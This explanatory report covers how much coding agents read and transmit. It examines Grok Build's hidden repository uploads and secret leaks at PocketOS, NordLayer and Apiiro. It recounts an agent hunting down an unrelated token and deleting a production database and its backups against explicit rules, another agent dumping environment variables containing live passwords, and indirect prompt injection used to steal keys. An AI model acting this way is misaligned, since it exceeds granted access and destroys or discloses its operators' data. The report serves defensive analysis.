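# Information minimization for coding agents that explore codebases

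## What coding agents read, and two principles for limiting it

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to search a software project, read and edit its files, and run commands until it has a result to return. Developers use these agents to fix bugs, add features and understand unfamiliar code. They usually start the agent inside a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and change history. The agent can open nearly everything in that folder and often much outside it, although most tasks concern only a small part of what it can open. Information minimization is the idea that the agent should read, and send elsewhere, only what its task requires. The idea draws on two older principles, one from computer security and one from data protection law, which restrict different things.

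### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs a program around it, the harness, to open files and run commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a shell command that prints the contents of a file. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message for the user, which can take hundreds of calls.

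The model's context at a given step is all the text it is given, including every file passage it has read in the session and not dropped. Codex does not rely on the server to store earlier steps, so the harness sends the whole accumulated prompt each time. Suppose an agent reads ten files of 150 lines, one per step. The request after the first file contains 150 lines of file text, the next one 300, and the last one 1,500. In total, the harness sends 150 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 8,250 lines to show the model 1,500 different ones. For *n* reads of *s* lines each, the total is *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so the traffic grows quadratically, as Bolin concedes. Caching saves the provider most of the repeated computation but does not reduce the amount of text sent.

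As a session nears the context's maximum size, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing the history with something shorter. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the replacement is a summary that keeps the user's requests and key snippets of code. Detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. So an agent that reads a lot can lose the user's instruction to stay out of a folder.

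The model usually runs on a company's servers. Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, but Anthropic's *Data usage* confirms that it sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. The prompts include passages from files. This arrangement is not necessary. Codex users can change the address where the harness sends its requests, so a team could use its own server.

### Four sets

For example, a repository of 2,000 files might have a date-parsing bug that makes invoices from 3 April show up as 4 March. To fix it correctly, an agent needs to read 300 lines in 3 files. The agent searches the repository and reads 1,500 lines in 10 files, including 240 of the 300 it needs.

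The *reachable set* is everything the agent could open with the access it has. Here it contains all 2,000 files, and it usually extends beyond the repository. Claude Code can read files outside the folder where the user started it, which Anthropic describes as useful for consulting system libraries and dependencies. The tool also has a sandbox, which the operating system enforces around shell commands. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that, by default, these commands can't write outside the working folder but can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. The agent's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox, under separate permission rules. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that the tool has no file restrictions out of the box and that, once a user approves a prompt, it can reach protected university data or authentication keys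 on the same machine.

The *read set* is the files or lines that entered the agent's context during the task, in this case 1,500 lines in 10 files. A text search may scan all 2,000 files locally, but only the lines it prints reach the model and count toward the read set. Even so, a search for the word "date" can easily print a line from a file that nobody meant the agent to see. Some harnesses hand part of the exploring to subagents, which work in their own context and return a summary. This keeps the main context short but does not shrink the read set, because a model has still read the files.

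The *needed set* is the smallest set of files or lines that suffices for the task, which in the example is 300 lines in 3 files. The agent read 1,260 lines outside this set and missed 60 lines in it. Researchers measure the first kind of error with precision and the second with recall.

The *transmitted set* is the data that leaves the machine, whether or not the model reads it. With a remote model and a harness that only runs the loop, it is the 1,500 lines plus the rest of the prompt. If the model runs on the developer's own computer, the set could be empty. It can also be far larger than the read set, since a command can upload a file without printing any of it. The web version of Claude Code clones the repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, so the provider's computers hold all 2,000 files even if the model opens only 10.

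An agent's *context footprint* is the size and sensitivity of what it reads and transmits in a task. This measure is more useful than line count alone, because five lines of passwords matter more than a thousand lines of published code.

### Least privilege

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* surveyed how to guard stored information against unauthorized use. Nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, so they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program that goes wrong can harm only what it can access. The principle also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

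They cited the military rule of need to know as an example. Under that rule, an officer with a security clearance may see a document only if the officer's duties require it. The equivalent for a coding agent would be that a developer's general trust in the tool does not justify reading the payroll folder while it repairs a date parser.

Another of the eight principles, a companion to least privilege, is that a system should start with no access and list the conditions that permit it, rather than start with full access and list the exceptions. The reason is that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A legitimate user who is wrongly refused access will complain, but if an administrator forgets to forbid something, everything keeps working and the hole may stay open for years.

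The Claude Code sandbox uses both designs. Writing follows the no-access default, so commands may write only in the working folder and any others the user lists. Reading follows the opposite default, so commands may read files unless the user denies access. A user who forgets to list a build folder as writable will see the build fail in the first minute, but one who forgets to deny a folder of keys gets no error and may not notice until the keys are misused. Anthropic supplies an example of how to reverse the read default with a few lines of settings that deny the home directory and re-allow the project. That would protect the keys in the home directory but leave all 2,000 files of the repository readable.

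Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, make the broader complaint that coding agents routinely invert the 1975 default, because once installed they inherit the user's access to files, credentials and network. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat low-risk reads as something a system has to authorize, just as it has to authorize high-consequence writes such as deleting or overwriting. A harness can authorize both with capabilities, which are permissions for one kind of action on a defined set of resources. A program outside the model holds and checks these capabilities.

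Broad read access is not necessarily wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder called their principles warnings, not absolute rules. A violation signals possible trouble, and the designer should make sure that it is either accounted for or unimportant.

### Data minimization

The legal rule is in Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Neighbouring clauses require whoever collects the data to do so for specified purposes and not to keep it in identifiable form for longer than those purposes require. The ICO, the data protection regulator in the United Kingdom, which has its own version of the law, summarises the rule as working out the minimum you need, then holding that much and no more. Because the data must be "adequate", holding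 too little for the purpose can also breach the rule.

Personal data means information about an identified or identifiable living person. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, October 2026) reports that EU governments want to keep the existing definition in a pending reform of the law, with negotiations still ahead. Repositories contain more personal data than their owners may expect. The change history normally records the name and email address of everyone who contributed. Developers copy customer records into test files because real data exposes bugs that invented data does not, and they paste error logs with user names into the project's documentation. In the running example, one of the ten files might well be a test file of real birth dates.

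Often, though, the data minimization rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply. A repository, or the part of it that an agent processes, may contain no personal data. The regulation protects natural persons, so it does not cover a company's trade secrets unless they also concern an identifiable person. The same is true of most passwords, API keys and access tokens, which may be the most dangerous text in the repository. Article 2 also exempts "a purely personal or household activity", which would cover someone who has an agent tidy up a private script for family photographs. Police work and activities outside the scope of EU law are exempt too. For much of what coding agents read, data minimization is therefore good design practice rather than a legal requirement.

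Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, and a harness can apply it before the agent reads anything. Data minimization, as a design principle, limits what the agent reads, sends and keeps. An agent that could access all 2,000 files but opened only the 300 needed lines, and passed them to a model on the same machine, would do well on minimization and badly on least privilege. An agent restricted to ten files would do well on least privilege but badly on minimization if it read every file in full, including the birth dates, and left the transcript on a server for five years.

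Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for five years when consumer users allow it to train on their data, and for 30 days when they do not. The standard for commercial customers is also 30 days. Claude Code separately stores session transcripts in plain text on the developer's own disk, for 30 days by default, so a password the agent read now exists in a second place. Some organizations can arrange for no retention on the server, with exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the Claude Fable 5 models require retention by default, and the company may keep sessions it has flagged for policy violations for up to two years.

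### What a read costs and what it gains

Disclosure is the most obvious problem. Anything that enters a remote model's context leaves the machine, and the owner then depends on the provider's retention rules and security.

Files can also change what the agent does. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a file, a bug report or the output of a command, and so doesn't need direct access to the model. Greshake and colleagues wrote in 2023, as quoted by Hegelich and colleagues, that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". The harness may label a passage as tool output, but the model receives both the label and the passage as text, and nothing in the loop guarantees that it will treat the passage only as information. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat every resource behind a tool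 as both something to protect and a possible source of hostile text. Their example is an email inbox, but a repository that takes contributions from strangers also fits.

Prompt injection makes the set of files an agent can reach important even if the agent normally reads few of them. Under an attacker's instructions, it may open any file within reach and, if its network access is also open, send the contents away. Anthropic gives the theft of SSH keys, the files that let a developer log in to other machines, as an example of what a compromised agent could do without network isolation.

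The third cost is tokens, the small units of text that models process and providers bill for. Each unneeded line uses tokens on the step that reads it, then takes up room in the context on every later step until the harness drops it.

The benefit of reading more code is a correct repair. Suppose the 60 lines the agent missed belong to a report generator that relies on the faulty date order and silently swaps day and month back. The agent fixes the parser and its test passes, but every monthly report is now wrong. The need-to-know principle has the same weakness when applied to people. At Los Alamos during the Second World War, staff ran calculations for the atomic bomb on IBM machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and the work went slowly. Robert Oppenheimer got permission for the physicist Richard Feynman to tell them. Feynman said they then worked far faster and invented better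 methods.

### Why the needed set is hard to know in advance

Limiting what the agent reads is hard because nobody can identify the 300 necessary lines at the start. The user's report describes a symptom, an invoice with the wrong month, and doesn't name a file. Anthropic describes the usual sequence for a failing test: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit, and run the tests again. Each result determines the next step. The agent may open the currency module because it sits next to the parser, and find nothing there. The repair doesn't need those lines, but the agent has no grounds for ruling out the module without looking at some of it.

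Even in hindsight, the needed set is not always unique. One developer might fix a bug in the parser, while another might fix it in the import routine that feeds the parser, and each fix requires reading different lines. The needed set also depends on who does the work, since a model that already knows a public date library well does not need to open its source code.

This makes least privilege awkward to apply to single files. A tight limit set before the task starts depends on a guess about which files the agent will need. If the limit widens as the agent learns more, a running program is requesting changes to its own access. Saltzer and Schroeder, who knew this problem from the time-sharing machines of the 1970s, called such changes "a severe complication" at every level of protection they considered.

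## Grok Build: a coding tool that uploaded more than its model read

In July 2026 a security researcher who publishes as cereblab found that Grok Build, a command-line coding agent from xAI, sent far more data than its model read. Version 0.2.93 copied whole repositories, including their change history, to an xAI storage bucket on Google's cloud, even when the model opened no files. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI.

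### Capturing the traffic

Grok Build encrypts what it sends, so recording the network connection shows addresses and sizes but no contents. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, cereblab (2026) used a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet, to read the contents. The proxy decrypts each request, saves a copy, encrypts it again and passes it on to the real server. This works only if the application accepts the proxy's security certificate in place of the server's. Some programs accept only one particular certificate, but Grok Build accepted any that the computer trusted, so cereblab set the computer to trust the proxy's.

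cereblab also built a throwaway repository in which every file contained a unique marker. One was a .env file, where projects commonly keep passwords and keys, with a fake API key and a fake database password. Any marker that turned up in the captured traffic identified the file it came from, and the test put no real credentials at risk.

### Two channels

When the agent read the .env file, it sent the contents to the model in a 48,070-byte request that included both fake secrets verbatim. Cereblab concedes that a remote model can't work on a file without receiving it, but complains that Grok Build did not mask the secrets first. The fake values did not look like real keys, so Grok Build could still have a filter that recognises the format of real keys and let these through.

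Grok Build then sent the same text off the machine a second time, in an archive of the session that it uploaded to storage. A password that the agent read once could therefore end up in a stored copy as well as in the model's context.

The storage channel also carried files that the agent had not read. To test for this, cereblab planted a marker in a file called never_read_canary.txt in a real project and gave Grok Build the prompt "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." Grok Build still sent 152,102 bytes to the storage address, and the server accepted them. The upload was a git bundle, a single file from which a repository can be reconstructed. cereblab reconstructed the repository and recovered 47 files, four commits (saved versions of the project) and the planted marker. A second, unrelated project gave the same result, with a bundle of 31,743 bytes.

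In an earlier control run, cereblab had told the agent not to read any files and then searched the requests to the model for the marker of an unopened file. The model had followed the instruction, and the marker did not appear. Anyone who checked only those requests would have concluded that unread files stayed on the machine.

### What 27,800 to 1 measures

The most widely repeated number is cereblab's rounded ratio of 27,800 between the data uploaded to storage and the data sent to the model. It comes from a different run, on a repository of about 12 GB filled with random data that the agent never read. The proxy recorded 73 large uploads to storage of about 75 MB each, totaling 5,476,083,317 bytes (5.10 GiB). Requests to the model totaled 196,705 bytes (about 192 KB), which gives a ratio of about 27,839.

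The ratio is good evidence that the upload was separate from the model's work, since 192 KB of requests can't contain 5 GiB of random files. The same capture also shows 76 storage requests succeeding after the server began to refuse requests to the model because the account had used up its free allowance.

The ratio is weaker evidence of how much more Grok Build sent than the task needed, although the press often presented it that way. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* gives the ratio as about 26,000 and describes the 192 KB as what the coding task required. But nobody measured what the task required, and cereblab did not record the prompt for that run. The files held random data, which no task needs. The agent read none of them, so the 192 KB must have been mostly standing instructions, tool descriptions and conversation.

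The ratio also depends heavily on the size of the repository, because the upload grows with the repository and its history, while the model traffic grows with the length of the session. cereblab stopped the 12 GB capture while uploads were still running. If all 12 GB had been uploaded with the same model traffic, the ratio would have been about 61,000. For the project with the 152,102-byte bundle, the same 196,705 bytes of model traffic would give a ratio of about 0.8, even though every tracked file (one a developer has added to the project's Git history) left the machine. A low ratio therefore doesn't show that a tool sends only what its model reads, and the planted file is a better test of that.

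### What a log of the agent's reads would have missed

Even a complete log of the files the agent opened would have missed the upload. In the run where the agent only had to reply "OK", that log would have been empty, but Grok Build transmitted 47 files and their history. A read log records tool calls, and the upload did not involve one. Cantina's *Every agent will have a grok build moment* describes an independent test in which the security company turned off all of the agent's tools, so the model could not read a file or run a command. A background collector in the harness still uploaded the repository.

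Grok Build's own diagnostic log contained traces of the uploads. One user who commented on the analysis found 339 entries for queued archives across four folders, including the user's entire home directory. Two others told The Stack that their logs also pointed to uploads of private repositories (*Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*). A queue entry shows only that the program prepared an archive to send, while the traffic capture showed the bytes leaving and the server accepting them.

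cereblab at first wrongly concluded that the large uploads were failing, because a tool that counts a single process's network traffic had shown less than 1 MB. A separate process was doing the uploading, and some of the data went directly to Google's addresses without passing through xAI's. cereblab retracted the conclusion after the proxy capture. Compression can also hide a leak, because searching the raw traffic for the marker won't find it inside a compressed bundle. A useful capture therefore has to cover every process and destination, and someone has to unpack the large transfers.

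cereblab ran a comparison with other coding agents as well. According to The Hacker News, Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini sent none in an idle test, but its run on a realistic task hit a usage limit before it finished, so the result for Gemini is incomplete.

### Why the obvious settings did not help

Many coding agents let the user list files that the harness will not open for the model. Such a deny rule would not have stopped Grok Build's upload, because the collector did not use the tools that the rule governs. Cantina's test was stricter than any such list, since it denied the model every file. A deny rule on the .env file would have kept the password out of the model's context, but if git tracked the file, the password would still have gone to storage in the bundle.

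Blocking the upload at the network would have been awkward too. In the captures that cereblab kept, model requests and storage uploads went to the same xAI host and differed only in the path after the host name, so a firewall that filters by host could not have stopped the uploads without also blocking the model.

Privacy-minded users were most likely to find the "Improve the model" setting, which controls whether xAI may train on a user's data. cereblab had switched it off before capturing the 152,102-byte bundle, but the server's settings for the client still enabled uploads, and the client applied them. Separate settings controlled training and data collection, and only the training setting had a visible switch.

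A third kind of setting controls what the company retains after the data arrives. SpaceXAI told Cantina that the collection did not include users who had opted out of retention or whose plans ruled it out, and Cantina says this matched what it observed. cereblab tested the tool's /privacy command, which the company recommended after the news broke, and found that it changes retention but does not block what the tool sends. The company's assurance may well be true, but a retention setting protects users less than a program that never sends the file.

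The user with the 339 log entries tested one local setting that did block the repository upload, even when other settings forced uploads on. The setting, disable_codebase_upload in Grok Build's configuration file, did not cover the session archive, which needed separate settings.

### Deleted secrets in git history

The bundle was more sensitive than a copy of the current files because it included the history. Git, which most developers use to track changes, stores a snapshot of the project at each commit. Each commit points to the one before it, so anyone with the history can work back from the latest commit to the first.

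Suppose a developer commits a configuration file containing a database password on Monday, then deletes that line and commits again on Tuesday. A search of the folder's current files won't find the password, but Monday's snapshot still contains it because the second commit added a new snapshot without changing the old one. A bundle of the full history includes both snapshots, so anyone who reconstructs the repository from it can open Monday's version with one command.

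Cantina found that Grok Build collected everything reachable from the current commit in this way, including files that developers had deleted from the project. An agent's context footprint can therefore include passwords that no longer appear in any file it could open normally. Rewriting the history can remove a secret from one repository, but not from copies already sent elsewhere, so The Hacker News advises former users to replace every credential that Grok Build read or that was in a tracked file or the history.

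Developers often tell git to ignore .env files to keep them out of the history. cereblab's fake .env file was tracked, and the original analysis did not test an ignored one. The Hacker News reports that an ignored, never-committed file stayed out of the bundle. If the agent read that file during a task, its contents would still go to the model.

### What the captures left open, and what xAI did

cereblab did not show that xAI trained its models on the uploaded code, and Cantina found no evidence that it had. The captures establish that the data left the machine and that xAI's servers accepted and stored it. They do not show that anyone at the company looked at it. cereblab also watched smaller uploads from repositories of 64 MB, 600 MB and 3 GB but kept the log only for the 12 GB run. The analysis says that the installation script and quick-start guide do not mention the upload, and allows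 that some other xAI document might.

Some users made broader claims. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes one user who ran the tool in a home directory and reported seeing it upload SSH keys, a password manager's database, documents and photos. The bundles that cereblab reconstructed support the narrower claim that tracked files and their history left the machine.

cereblab published the analysis over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. By 13 July the uploads had stopped. cereblab retested the same version six times and saw no storage requests, because xAI had changed a setting on its server that the client obeys. The speed was welcome, but it also means that a clean capture covers only the server settings in force that day. The Hacker News reports that the upload code was still present in version 0.2.99, where the same server setting held it off, so xAI could have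 turned it back on without an update.

The company said it had switched off retention by default on 12 July and was deleting the data it already held. Musk promised that everything uploaded up to then would be "completely and utterly deleted". About two hours after the company's announcement, Cantina found that the storage service still recognised the names of some uploaded archives. Cantina could not retrieve any code from them and does not treat the recognised names as proof that the deletion failed. No independent audit has confirmed the deletion, according to TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*.

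On 15 July xAI released Grok Build's source code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Willison looked through the 844,530 lines and found remnants of the upload code, apparently disabled. The function for uploading session archives now just returns an error. Outsiders can now check what the client is built to do, but they still can't see what happened to the uploaded data on xAI's servers.

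xAI has not explained why Grok Build uploaded full repositories by default, how long it kept them or how many users it affected. The nearest thing to a reason is a remark by Musk, reported by Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, that retaining some data helps with debugging. Gergely objects that neither the change history nor the .env files would be of any use for that. The objection is a little too strong, since a developer trying to reproduce a fault may need the exact state of the project. But that could justify asking a user for one repository after one failure. It does not explain collecting the repository in a session where the agent's whole job was to reply "OK".

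## Secrets exposed in ordinary work: the PocketOS, NordLayer and Apiiro cases

Grok Build's upload ran outside the agent's loop, but agents also come across passwords and keys during ordinary work. In three cases from 2026, this went wrong without an attacker. At PocketOS, an agent found an access token and used it to delete the company's database. In a case from NordLayer, an agent that was missing a configuration file read live passwords instead. The security company Apiiro found that Claude Code had been saving passwords in a settings file, which developers then published.

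A secret can do harm at four steps. It enters the model's context when the agent reads it. If the model runs remotely, the next request carries it to the provider. The agent or the harness may write it to a file or log, where it outlasts the session. Finally, someone may use it, possibly the agent itself. Reading less addresses the first step. An agent that never reads a password can't send, save or use it, unless the password reaches the session another way, such as the developer typing it.

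The first two steps happen easily. Roleke, who sells a gateway for traffic between coding agents and their providers, planted realistic fake secrets in six software projects and logged every message that agents such as Codex and Claude Code sent to their providers. When one prompt told the agents to look around the codebase and help with setup, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. Setting up a project is a common request, but this prompt encourages agents to open configuration files, so the result is only weak evidence of what they send when fixing bugs.

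### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is founder Crane's first-hand account of what happened to the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and all its volume-level backups (a volume is a disk in the cloud) with a single request to Railway, which hosted them.

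Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026 and says the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment separate from production. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that, to get the authority to do so, it searched the local files and found a Railway token. The token was in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created it to add and remove custom web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes and did not ask for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion erased them too.

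PocketOS first had to use a three-month-old backup, which lacked reservations and customer sign-ups that rental offices needed that weekend. Railway later restored the lost data from off-site disaster backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, though the loss seems to have been temporary given the later recovery.

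Crane also published a written explanation in which the agent admitted that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises skepticism because some of the details come from the chatbot. That seems right, since a model composes such an explanation afterwards and may not accurately describe why the agent acted. The deletion itself is better supported, since Railway had to restore the data.

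The harm came when the agent used the token, but limiting the agent to the files the staging task required would have kept it from reading the token at all. Something outside the model would have had to enforce that limit, because the agent had already decided that the job included deleting a volume before it looked for a token, so the token seemed relevant.

### NordLayer: every variable on the machine

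*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. A rule about files would not have been enough to prevent this. The case comes from NordLayer, which sells security products to businesses and so has an interest in such stories.

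An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. Developers often keep credentials in these variables to avoid writing them into the code. A program normally passes its variables to any program it launches. An agent that a developer starts from a terminal therefore inherits the terminal's variables, as do the agent's shell commands, and the agent can print them all with one short command.

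Suppose the agent needs the address of a test database, which is stored in one of the machine's 60 environment variables. Printing that variable reveals only a harmless address, but printing all 60 might also reveal the production password and a token for the payroll system. Everything printed enters the context and, if the model is remote, goes to the provider, which discloses the secrets even if no attacker ever sees them.

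The same article describes an assistant that admitted leaking production passwords and HR tokens after it repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. A model's admission is weak evidence, as it was at PocketOS. A network traffic capture, like the one cereblab made of Grok Build, would better establish which passwords left a machine.

A narrower read set would have blocked this case at the first step if it had covered command output as well as files. A list of forbidden files would have missed the variables. It's safer to start the agent with only the variables its task needs, so that even a full listing contains nothing dangerous. For configuration files, the harness could show setting names and hide their values, which is often enough to identify a missing setting.

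### Apiiro: approved commands with passwords inside

Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in .claude/settings.local.json in the project folder. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the rule is sometimes a pattern that covers a family of commands and sometimes the exact command. When the rule is an exact command that contains a password, the file stores the password in plain text.

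*Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a typical case in which a developer asks Claude Code to check a test database. The agent copies the password from the project's configuration into a command starting with `PGPASSWORD=` and proposes to run it. When the developer permanently approves the command, the whole line is saved in the settings file, including the password. In a first-person account from March 2026, ironPeak describes glancing at such prompts for half a second before allowing them, and later finding the settings file in a repository with secrets in it. Secrets accumulate as developers approve more commands. Apiiro found a real secret in one in ten settings files larger than 8 KB, but in fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

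The file is supposed to stay on the developer's machine. When Claude Code first writes it inside a git repository, it adds the file to the user's global ignore list, which tells git on that computer to leave it out. It does not add the file to the project's own ignore list, which would be copied with the project. The global list doesn't help if someone clones the project to another computer, or if the folder becomes a repository only later. It also has no effect if git already tracks the file, in which case Claude Code writes every new approval to the tracked copy.

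Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that developers must have created these files and checked them in manually, since the tool ignores the ones it creates. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes the reply at length. His explanation is hard to reconcile with Apiiro's finding that, in 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit with Claude as co-author had changed the file. This doesn't prove that the agent chose to include it, because a developer who tells Claude Code to commit everything would leave the same trace, but "manually" is a poor description of that too. Cornelißen adds that Claude Code's instructions for commits warn against including .env and credentials.json but do not mention its own settings file.

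### Reconciling the counts

Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the local settings file. The published totals for exposed secrets appear to differ. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in local settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere, a total of 2,282.

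The missing 257 come from counting files as secrets. The 1,122 files contain 1,379 distinct secrets, according to the breakdown in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Another 1,160 secrets were found elsewhere, bringing the total to 2,539. Of those 1,160, 734 appeared only in older versions of the local file, and the other 426 were in the remaining places.

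| Where Apiiro found the secrets | Distinct secrets |
|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file (1,122 files) | 1,379 |
| Only in older versions of that file | 734 |
| Elsewhere, including shared settings files and saved agent conversations | 426 |
| Total | 2,539 |

Apiiro counted a value as a secret only if it looked like a known type of key, or was a password or token listed next to a public server's address. An AI model also had to confirm each one. Apiiro did not try any of the secrets, so nobody knows how many still work, though one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro sells security products too. The 1,379 secrets included 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. The most serious included the owner password of a medical-records database.

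At least some of these secrets could have been caught earlier. A user reported the problem to Anthropic in August 2025, and a bot closed the report in January after 60 days without activity. By April 2026, the security company Lakera had searched packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, for the same file. It found the file in 428 of roughly 46,500 packages, and 33 of the files, in 30 packages, held live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026).

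Cherny sensibly advised using a secret scanner, a program that searches a repository for credentials, but scanners don't catch everything. Apiiro ran two common ones on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 files and TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed the same 215. Scanners are good at recognising keys with a fixed prefix and a long random string, but a password in the middle of a command can look like an ordinary word.

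Cherny also recommended auto mode, in which classifiers handle routine permission prompts. A commenter pointed out that auto mode can still save a sensitive command, and Cherny called this a "good catch", according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026). Anthropic is considering a built-in scan for secrets but has not announced a date.

In this case the harm began at the third step, when the harness wrote the secret to a file. A narrower read set would have stopped the agent from copying a password out of a configuration file, as in Cornelißen's example, but it would not have stopped a developer from typing one. The direct remedy is to save a pattern instead of the full command, or to mask the password before saving. Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code writes full approved commands to a project file by default,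 so the feature can evidently work without storing them there.

### How much of the problem is due to agents

Developers leaked secrets long before they had coding agents. AI CERTS's *Secret Sprawl 2026* reports that GitGuardian, which scans for credentials, counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub repositories in 2025, 34% more than the year before. That is about 11,000 times Apiiro's total. The two counts use different methods and cover different periods, but the settings file clearly accounts for a small share of leaked secrets.

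GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of the commits that Claude Code co-authored, compared with 1.5% of all the commits it scanned. This difference doesn't show that the agent doubles the risk, because people who use agents may work on newer projects, which need more keys, and agents may make larger commits, which have more room for a secret. GitGuardian notes that scanning later narrowed the gap.

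Agents do give developers new places to put a key. Radware's *The New .env* examined instruction files, which contain a project's guidance for coding agents. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential through such a file, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. Developers probably paste a live key there to make the agent work. Harnesses commonly load these files at the start of a session, so the key enters the context no matter how little the agent explores.

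Once a secret is public, it tends to stay public for months. Half of the repositories in Apiiro's main count had exposed the file for at least 217 days. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* cites a 2025 Verizon report in which the median time to deal with a leaked secret in a public repository was 94 days.

### Keys that the agent never sees

An agent often has a good reason to use a credential, such as checking a test database, but it doesn't need to read the credential to do that. With brokered credentials, a separate service holds the key and acts for the agent. *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents* (Dodds, 2026) recommends keeping keys out of the model's context. Dodds writes for Kody, a company that sells this kind of service.

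Suppose an agent at PocketOS has to add a web domain. It sends the broker a request that names the domain but contains no token. The broker checks that the agent is allowed to do this, attaches the Railway token, forwards the request and returns Railway's response. The token never enters the agent's context, so it can't reach the model's provider, a saved command or a transcript from there. The agent still has to identify itself to the broker, but it can use a credential that expires after the session and that Railway doesn't accept.

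Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* promotes a similar separation in the company's own sandbox, and NVIDIA advises using a dedicated secrets manager to keep secrets out of the agent's reach. Cornelißen suggests a simpler measure, which is to put the name of an environment variable in the command instead of the password, so that the settings file records only the name. But the password is still in the agent's environment, so an agent that prints every variable, as in the NordLayer case, would read it.

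Brokers have weaknesses too. If the agent requests a service's full configuration, the response may contain other passwords, and the broker will pass them along unless it filters them out. A broker also keeps many keys in one place, which makes it a valuable target. And it has to support every service the agent uses, or developers will go back to pasting keys.

### Is the token the real fault?

A broker alone would not have saved PocketOS's database. If the broker had held the same over-broad token and forwarded all the agent's requests, the agent could have deleted the volume without seeing the token. This supports the argument that the real fault lies in what a credential permits and where people store it. NHI Mgmt Group, drawing on a post by the company PermitIO, argues that the damage an agent can do depends on its authority, and lists PocketOS as an example. It recommends permissions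 that cover one task, expire when the task ends and never exceed those of the person the agent works for.

For PocketOS this reply is largely correct. A token that could only manage domains would have limited the damage to domains, even if the agent had read every file on the machine. A short-lived token would probably have helped too, because a token left over from earlier domain work would have expired before the agent found it. Railway has since added a delay to deletions, which protects customers regardless of what their agents read.

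But PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this kind of access, so it could not have known to narrow the permission. Keeping the agent away from unrelated files would have protected the company despite that mistake. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises restricting an agent's context to the minimum files and content the task needs.

Narrow permissions also protect less when the harm is disclosure. A password that can only read a medical database may have exactly the scope its job requires, but anyone who finds it on GitHub can still read the patients' records. Expiry is more useful against this kind of harm. If the credentials in Apiiro's study had each lasted an hour, those in the typical affected repository would have been useless for nearly seven months by the time the researchers found them.

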